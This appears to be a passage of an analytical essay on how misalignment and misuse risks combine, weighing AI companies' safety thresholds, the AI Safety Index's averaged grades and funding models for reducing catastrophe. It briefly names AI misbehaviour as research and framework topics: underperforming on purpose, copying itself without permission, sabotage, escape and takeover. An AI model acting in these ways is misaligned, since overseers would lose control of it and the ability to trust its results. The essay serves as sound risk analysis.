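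In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a new model had reached its framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Crossing this one threshold was enough to require stronger safeguards, which covered both abuse by users and the model's own alignment. OpenAI may not keep this structure, since Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

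Separate thresholds protect a route only if some threshold covers it. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that crossed the "High" threshold for biology and no other would have to meet requirements on security and misuse, but none on misalignment. This makes some sense, because a misaligned system that can't hack would find it harder to escape. But it makes protection on the misalignment route depend on how well OpenAI measures hacking ability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists several abilities directly relevant to misalignment, such as underperforming on purpose and copying oneself without permission, as topics for further research rather than as categories with thresholds.

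Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a threshold for misalignment that applies to AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Two other thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and a fourth concerns AI that can automate research. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry.

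Most of the recommendations describe an argument that a developer should be able to make. For known weapons, a developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. For sabotage, it should show that its systems won't carry any out. A convincing case about sabotage does not strengthen the case about weapons. At the threshold for automated research, the developer must address all the threats together, covering outside users and thieves, malicious insiders up to its own chief executive, and the possibility that the model itself has dangerous goals.

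Anthropic leaves more room for trade-offs in its own decisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required it to keep risks below acceptable levels, but it loosened that commitment in February 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall level of risk and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify that risk. If the overall level is what counts, strong protection against one danger can make up for weak protection against another.

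Google DeepMind (2025) combines the two approaches. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added tracked capability levels in some domains. It also describes "holistic" assessments that end with an explicit decision about whether a risk is acceptable. How much one domain can offset another would then depend on whether decision-makers consider each danger alone or all of them together.

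A requirement to clear every threshold resembles the weakest-link form, because once a company has met the standard for one danger, doing better on that danger doesn't bring release any closer. But the rule makes sense under any form, so adopting it doesn't show that anyone at the company thinks overall survival equals the lowest strength. Suppose a company may release a model only if its protection against each of three dangers has a strength of at least 0.99. By the lower Fréchet–Hoeffding bound, overall survival is then at least 0.97, however much the dangers overlap. A company can rely on that floor without knowing σ, which is the best argument for thresholds.

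The test can reject a model that is safer overall than one it accepts. If the dangers are independent, a model with strengths of 0.98, 0.999 and 0.999 would fail with an overall survival of 0.978, while a model with 0.99 on all three would pass with only 0.970. The guaranteed minimum also falls as the number of dangers grows. With ten dangers at 0.99 each, it is 0.90.

Anthropic does make an explicit weakest-link claim, but about companies. It says it can't commit alone to its industry-wide recommendations because, if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It promises to follow the recommendations when it is confident that its competitors are following them too. Cornes and Hartley's contributors behave the same way under the weakest-link rule. As with weight security, the claim fits misuse better than misalignment, because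 a malicious user can switch to a laxer company.

### Averaging the grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead averages scores across domains. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. Reviewers gave letter grades, worth from 4.3 points for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall grade.

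This is the additive form. A point gained in any domain adds a sixth of a point to the total, so a good grade for openness fully offsets a bad one for existential safety. The existential safety domain covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people. The table compares the published scores with the scores that two other rules would give. The last two columns use the lowest number of points that each letter grade can stand for.

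| Company | Existential safety | Published average | Geometric mean | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | 2.66 (C+) | 2.45 (C+) | 1.3 (D+) |
| OpenAI | D+ | 2.28 (C) | 2.05 (C) | 1.3 (D+) |
| Google DeepMind | D | 2.01 (C) | 1.87 (C−) | 1.0 (D) |
| Meta | F | 1.32 (D+) | 0 (F) | 0 (F) |

For the top three companies, averaging and multiplying give nearly the same answer. Meta shows the difference. It rose from sixth place to fourth, with a D+ overall, while failing in existential safety. Under a product, one F that is worth nothing brings the total to nothing. (An F covers any score below 0.7, so Meta's true figure may be a little better than zero.)

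The domains cover practices, such as whistleblower protection and published risk assessments, that help on several routes to catastrophe. Sharing little information doesn't make a catastrophe inevitable, and some practices can make up for gaps in others, as when outside testers catch a danger that a company's own staff missed. Averaging the domains is therefore a reasonable way to describe a company's conduct. It would be a poor way to describe safety, because a company with no protection on one route could still have a high average.

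Averaging also keeps information that a minimum would discard. Six of the nine companies got an F in existential safety, so a weakest-link index would tie Meta with Mistral, which came last with 0.33. One unusually harsh reviewer in a single domain can lower a minimum much more than an average of six domains.

An average is a poor way to steer effort. A company that wanted a better overall grade would work wherever a point was easiest to gain, just as someone with an additive goal in Elga's experiment should put the whole budget on the most responsive threat. Signing a voluntary code or publishing the standing instructions that a chatbot receives is much easier than working out how to control a system more capable than its makers. The three leading companies all have their best grade in information sharing and their worst in existential safety. One would expect this pattern if they were pursuing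 the easiest points, but also if controlling advanced AI were simply hard, so it doesn't show that the Index has changed anyone's priorities.

The Future of Life Institute reduces the problem by printing the domain grades beside the overall one, and it names existential safety as the weakest domain across the industry. Its reviewers also criticise the companies' frameworks for setting thresholds that nobody can measure and for not making clear who has the authority to stop a release. Without numbers, nobody can calculate the floor that the thresholds guarantee, and if executives can overrule the result, the thresholds may not guarantee one.

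The Index also barely measures the security of model weights, where protection against misuse and misalignment overlaps most. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on it, so the institute can't grade that spending. A company that spent heavily on weight security would reduce the risk from both routes but get little credit in any of the six domains.

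## How much is further work on an already strong route worth?

A company that wants a better average grade will work wherever points are easy to gain, and a company that only has to meet a threshold can stop once it has met it. Neither rule helps a funder decide whether more work on an already well-protected route is worthwhile.

Further work on an already strong route may achieve little for three reasons. There may be little risk left to remove, since a route with a 0.9 chance of going well can gain at most ten percentage points. Other routes may ruin many of the futures the work saves (the overlap). The work may also weaken another route (a harmful spillover). Someone who wants to move money away from alignment because it is in good shape could have any of these reasons in mind, but only the overlap depends on how the routes combine.

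### Halving a risk

Many safety measures remove a share of the existing risk. A monitor that catches half of all dangerous actions roughly halves the risk on its route, whether that risk is 40% or 10%, so it removes fewer percentage points of risk on the safer route. If the routes have strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, halving the risk raises the strong route's strength to 0.95 or the weak route's to 0.8. The table shows the resulting gains in overall survival, in percentage points. The rows for 0.5 and 0.25 use the Clayton formula.

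| σ | Halve the strong route's risk | Halve the weak route's risk | Weak gain divided by strong gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinity (additive) | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 1 (product) | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 17.2 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 17.0 | 21 |
| 0 (weakest link) | 0 | 20 | no finite ratio |

In every row, halving the weak route's risk gains at least 15 points more than halving the strong route's. The gap is already 15 points in the additive form, where the two routes never cause catastrophe in the same future, and there it comes entirely from the weak route having 40 points of risk and the strong route 10. The weakest-link form widens the gap only to 20 points, so most of the case for moving to the weak route doesn't depend on σ.

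If halving the risk costs the same on either route, a funder can ignore σ for the first two steps. Under every form, the best choice is to halve the weak route's risk twice, which brings that route to 0.8 and then to 0.9. Both routes are then at 0.9, and the form starts to matter. In the product form, halving either route's risk adds another 4.5 points. In the weakest-link form, the funder has to halve both risks to gain five points, because halving only one leaves the total at 0.9.

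Halving the risk may not cost the same on each route. The last failures on a well-studied route may be the hardest to prevent, or improvements there may be cheap because the field already has the people and tools. At the starting strengths, halving the strong route's risk is the better investment only if it costs less than a quarter as much as halving the weak route's risk in the additive form, or less than a sixth as much in the product form.

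### How cheap a point has to be

A funder who knows what one point of strength costs on each route can set aside how much risk remains, because scarce remaining risk already shows up as a high price per point. The comparison then depends on the overlap. A point on the strong route is the better buy only if it is cheaper than a point on the weak route by a factor of more than

(s_strong / s_weak)^(1/σ),

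which is the relative return from the constant-elasticity form turned upside down.

| σ | Factor at strengths of 0.9 and 0.6 | Factor at strengths of 0.99 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| infinity | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.21 |
| 0.25 | 5.1 | 1.46 |
| 0 | no price is low enough | no price is low enough |

Suppose a point against misuse costs $30 million and misalignment is the strong route, at 0.9. In the product form, a point against misalignment is the better buy if it costs less than $20 million. Elga and colleagues' rule for independent threats would give the same threshold. At a σ of 0.25, the threshold falls to about $6 million.

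If a point on the strong route costs more than a point on the weak one, the weak route is the better buy under every form in the table. If it costs less than a fifth as much, the strong route is better under every form except the strict weakest link and those close to it. Between those limits, the decision depends on the form. For misalignment and misuse, the most defensible σ is between about 0.6 and 1, which makes a point on the weak route worth 1.5 to 2 times as much as a point on the strong one. Cost estimates could easily be wrong by more than that, so for this pair of routes, improving them would probably help a funder more than a better estimate of σ.

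In the right-hand column, the form seems to hardly matter once both routes are above 90%, but a shared cause of failure would change that. If a shared cause accounts for 80% of the strong route's failures, and projects prevent failures evenly across causes, the return is 0.2 on the strong route and 0.92 on the weak one. A point on the weak route is then worth 4.6 times as much as a point on the strong one. The formula would need a σ of about 0.06 to give that ratio.

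### Adding the spillovers

Costs and overlaps still leave out what a project does to the other routes. Let *e* be the money spent on a project and R the return on each route. The full effect of a little more spending on the strong route is

dS/de = R_strong × (ds_strong/de) + R_weak × (ds_weak/de).

The first term is the direct effect, which is the number of points the money buys on the strong route multiplied by what each point is worth. The second is the spillover, positive or negative, valued at the weak route's return. A third route would add a third term of the same kind. A harm already included in the definition of a route's strength does not count again as a spillover.

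Because work on the weak route usually has the higher return, a small spillover onto that route can reverse the ranking of two projects. Suppose the same sum could raise either the probability of surviving misalignment from 0.90 to 0.92 or the probability of surviving misuse from 0.60 to 0.61. The table shows how many percentage points each project adds to overall survival, first with no spillover and then with the alignment project lowering or raising the probability of surviving misuse by half a point.

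| σ | Misuse project | Alignment project, no spillover | Alignment project, misuse route loses half a point | Alignment project, misuse route gains half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinity | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 1.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.36 | −0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

In the product form, the alignment project is better than the misuse project unless the harmful spillover occurs. At a σ of 0.5, the misuse project is better unless a helpful spillover occurs.

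In the bottom row, the alignment project's value comes entirely from its spillover, so even someone who believes in a strict weakest link has reason to fund alignment work that also obstructs misuse. Misuse projects have spillovers too, such as the laboratory supplier's checks that also hinder a misaligned system. Adding them to the misuse project's column would change the comparison again.

### When nobody knows σ

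Because overall survival is a probability, a funder who is unsure of σ should average the survival chances that each possible form gives, weighted by how likely that form is, rather than rely on a single best guess. The same weights apply to the returns to further work.

Suppose the funder thinks there is a 70% chance that the routes combine as a strict weakest link and a 30% chance that they are independent. At strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, the return on the strong route is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. This is the same return as if 82% of the futures saved were lost through the other route anyway. The table gives the returns at other levels of confidence.

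| Chance of the product form (otherwise weakest link) | Return on the strong route | Return on the weak route | How many times cheaper a point on the strong route must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | no price is low enough |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.99 | 16.5 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.97 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.5 |

Averaging σ gives the wrong return. In the 30% row the average σ is 0.3, and the Clayton formula then gives a return of 0.23 instead of 0.18. The error is much larger for someone who gives equal probability to the weakest-link and additive forms. Their average σ is infinite, which implies a return of 1 on the strong route when the correct figure is 0.5.

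Without spillovers, further work on the strong route has zero return only for someone who is certain of the weakest-link form. The overlap can't exceed 100%, so no form gives a negative return that could cancel the positive ones. But the return may still be too small to act on. At 10% confidence in the product form, a point on the strong route is worth funding only if it is more than sixteen times cheaper than a point on the weak route, and few funders will find one that cheap.

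But harmful spillovers can make the total negative. The alignment project that sets the misuse route back half a point loses 0.5 under the weakest link and gains 0.75 in the product form, so it does good on average only if the product form is more than 40% likely to be right.

The funder may also be wrong about which route is weak. If there is a one-in-five chance that the supposedly strong route is the weaker one, a small improvement to it has an expected return of 0.2 even under a strict weakest link. The ranking could change too, because research begun now may take ten years to pay off, and by then other people's work may have raised today's weak route above today's strong one.

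### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The argument so far has assumed that a catastrophe on any route is final. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies dangers that most people would survive, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism. In its model, the presence of one danger makes it more valuable to remove another.

Economists can measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that people would permanently give up to avert it, and express the cost as a permanent tax on consumption. The usual test is to avert a catastrophe if people are willing to pay more than the tax. This test works for a dam, but it can fail for a project large enough to change how rich everyone is, or for many small projects that together have that effect.

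In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to occur at a later date, and each would halve consumption. Risk aversion, η (eta), describes how much more a dollar matters to people as they get poorer. Here η is 2, so a dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. People would give up 33% of their consumption to avert a catastrophe if it were the only one. With both on the way, they would give up 40% to avert either one, because the other would leave them poorer and make a further loss hurt more.

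Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35%. Judged separately, both projects pass, because each is worth 40%. But once people have averted one catastrophe, averting the other is worth only 33% to them, which is less than it costs. Welfare is highest when they avert exactly one (−4.62), compared with −4.73 for averting both and −5 for averting neither.

In the full model, several independent kinds of catastrophe strike repeatedly at random dates, and each cuts consumption by a random fraction. With *w* for willingness to pay and τ (tau) for the tax, Martin and Pindyck convert both into units of utility:

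B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1.

For any set of catastrophes the benefits add and the costs multiply, so the best set to avert is the one with the largest value of

V = (1 + the sum of the B's) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)'s).

The best set of catastrophes to avert can leave out the one that society should choose if it could avert only one. Suppose one catastrophe has a benefit B of 1 and a cost K of 0.5, and two others each have a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. If society can avert only one, it should choose the first, which gives V = 1.33. Averting all three gives 1.37, but averting only the second and third gives the highest value, 1.41. Dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then considering the rest would miss this answer, so in general one has to compare every possible set.

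With two catastrophes, the rule becomes a hurdle. If society is going to avert the first, it should avert the second only if

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁.

For example, suppose η = 3 and people would give up 60% of consumption to avert the first catastrophe, which makes B₁ 5.25. They would give up 20% to avert the second, and averting it would cost 10%. In utility terms, the second project's benefit is about 2.4 times its cost, which is below the hurdle of 6.25, so the project fails.

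Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to a very deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes, using figures they describe as speculative. Each is worth averting when judged alone, but at η = 2 the best policy leaves out climate change and earthquakes. At η = 4 it leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes but includes climate change, because people that averse to risk care more about a rare but severe loss.

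Martin and Pindyck's model and the product form both treat the dangers as independent, but they lead to opposite advice. In the product form, removing the weak route's danger raises the return on the strong route, from 0.6 to 1 in the running example. In Martin and Pindyck's model, removing the first danger raises the hurdle for the second. The product form assumes that a catastrophe ends human civilisation, so preventing an AI takeover after a misuse catastrophe saves nobody. In Martin and Pindyck's model, misuse leaves survivors who are poorer. They have less to lose, but each loss hurts them more, and the second effect is larger whenever η is above 1. At η = 1 the two effects cancel and the one-at-a-time test is correct.

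Which model fits depends on the harm. A permanent loss of control over AI fits the product form or a similar model. A cyberattack that cripples the economy for a few years is closer to Martin and Pindyck's case. For harms like the cyberattack, weak protection against misuse is a reason to do more on misalignment, because misuse may already have made people poorer, and a further loss would then hurt them more.

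The hurdle also matters less for cheap projects. Suppose an alignment programme costs 0.1% of consumption and faces the same hurdle of 6.25. It passes if people would give up a little over 0.6% of consumption for what it achieves. Spending on that scale would hardly force anyone to choose between dangers, but a long halt to AI development could, because of the growth it might forgo.

Martin and Pindyck also allow for spillovers. A policy that cuts a catastrophe's frequency by some share gives the same share of B, the benefit of ending that catastrophe, and a policy that acts on two catastrophes gives the sum. With their rough figures at η = 2, B is 0.095 for nuclear terrorism and 0.049 for bioterrorism. A policy that ended the first and halved the second would give a benefit of about 0.12, a quarter more than an estimate that counted only nuclear terrorism. If the policy made bioterrorism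 more frequent instead, that would reduce the total by the corresponding share of bioterrorism's B.

### Dangers in later centuries

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that other risks, including those in the distant future, greatly reduce the value of removing any one risk. His *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. They had assumed that, without a biological catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years.

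Thorstad adds every other cause of extinction and holds the total risk per century, *r*, constant. Humanity then lasts about 1/*r* centuries on average. If *r* is 20%, close to what several writers on the subject estimate for this century, that is five centuries instead of the ten thousand in the original estimate, so preventing one extinction saves far fewer years of life. On the lowest of the three estimates of biological risk, the programme's cost per year of life saved rises from $31–$1,600 to $12,500–$625,000. If the programme reduces risk only in the present century, the cost is $60,000–$3.1 million. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

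He points out an awkward consequence for people who want to reduce extinction risk. They often argue that the risk is very high, but a high risk from other sources makes removing any single source less valuable.

This argument bears much more on whether to work on extinction risk at all than on which route to choose. Thorstad assumes for simplicity that biological and other catastrophes never fall in the same century. This is the additive form within each century, so his whole discount comes from later centuries, and that discount applies equally to every route. If each unit of survival probability is worth five centuries, halving the strong route's risk in the product form gains 0.15 of a century and halving the weak route's gains 0.9, which is still six times as much.

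The main reply is that risk may not stay high. If humanity gets through a dangerous period and then becomes safe for good, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, survival now is worth a great deal. He accepts this but doubts that it will happen. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, suggests it might happen through settlement in space or through a benign superintelligence that permanently neutralises the other dangers. Even a small chance of lasting safety would matter. If survivors of this century had a 1% chance of being safe for the next million years, and otherwise faced Thorstad's 20% risk per century, survival would be worth about 105 centuries instead of five.

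In the discussion of a related essay by Thorstad, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter objected that his result depends mostly on the assumption of constant risk, since a larger and more widely spread population should be harder to wipe out. Thorstad answered that population growth alone would probably not change the result much, and that in most models the risk has to keep falling exponentially, and fast, for humanity to have any chance of lasting indefinitely. Strictly, the risk can fall more slowly than that, as long as the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total. But it does have to keep falling, and we need some reason to expect that it will.

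A participant in a 2025 forum discussion, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, suggested that reducing near-term risk may barely change the chance of lasting safety and may mostly delay extinction slightly. This is the overlap problem spread over time. The 1% chance is an average over all the futures that survive this century, but a project saves only the futures that would otherwise have ended. A world that came that close to disaster may be worse than average at staying safe afterwards.

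Later centuries would affect the choice between routes if work on one of them were more likely to bring lasting safety. On the same million-year assumption, raising the chance of lasting safety by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth about one century, slightly more than the value of halving the weak route's risk. Alignment work more obviously contributes to lasting safety, since a benign superintelligence has to be aligned. But a superintelligence that faithfully served a tyrant could make his rule permanent, so part of that value comes from work to keep such systems out of the wrong hands.
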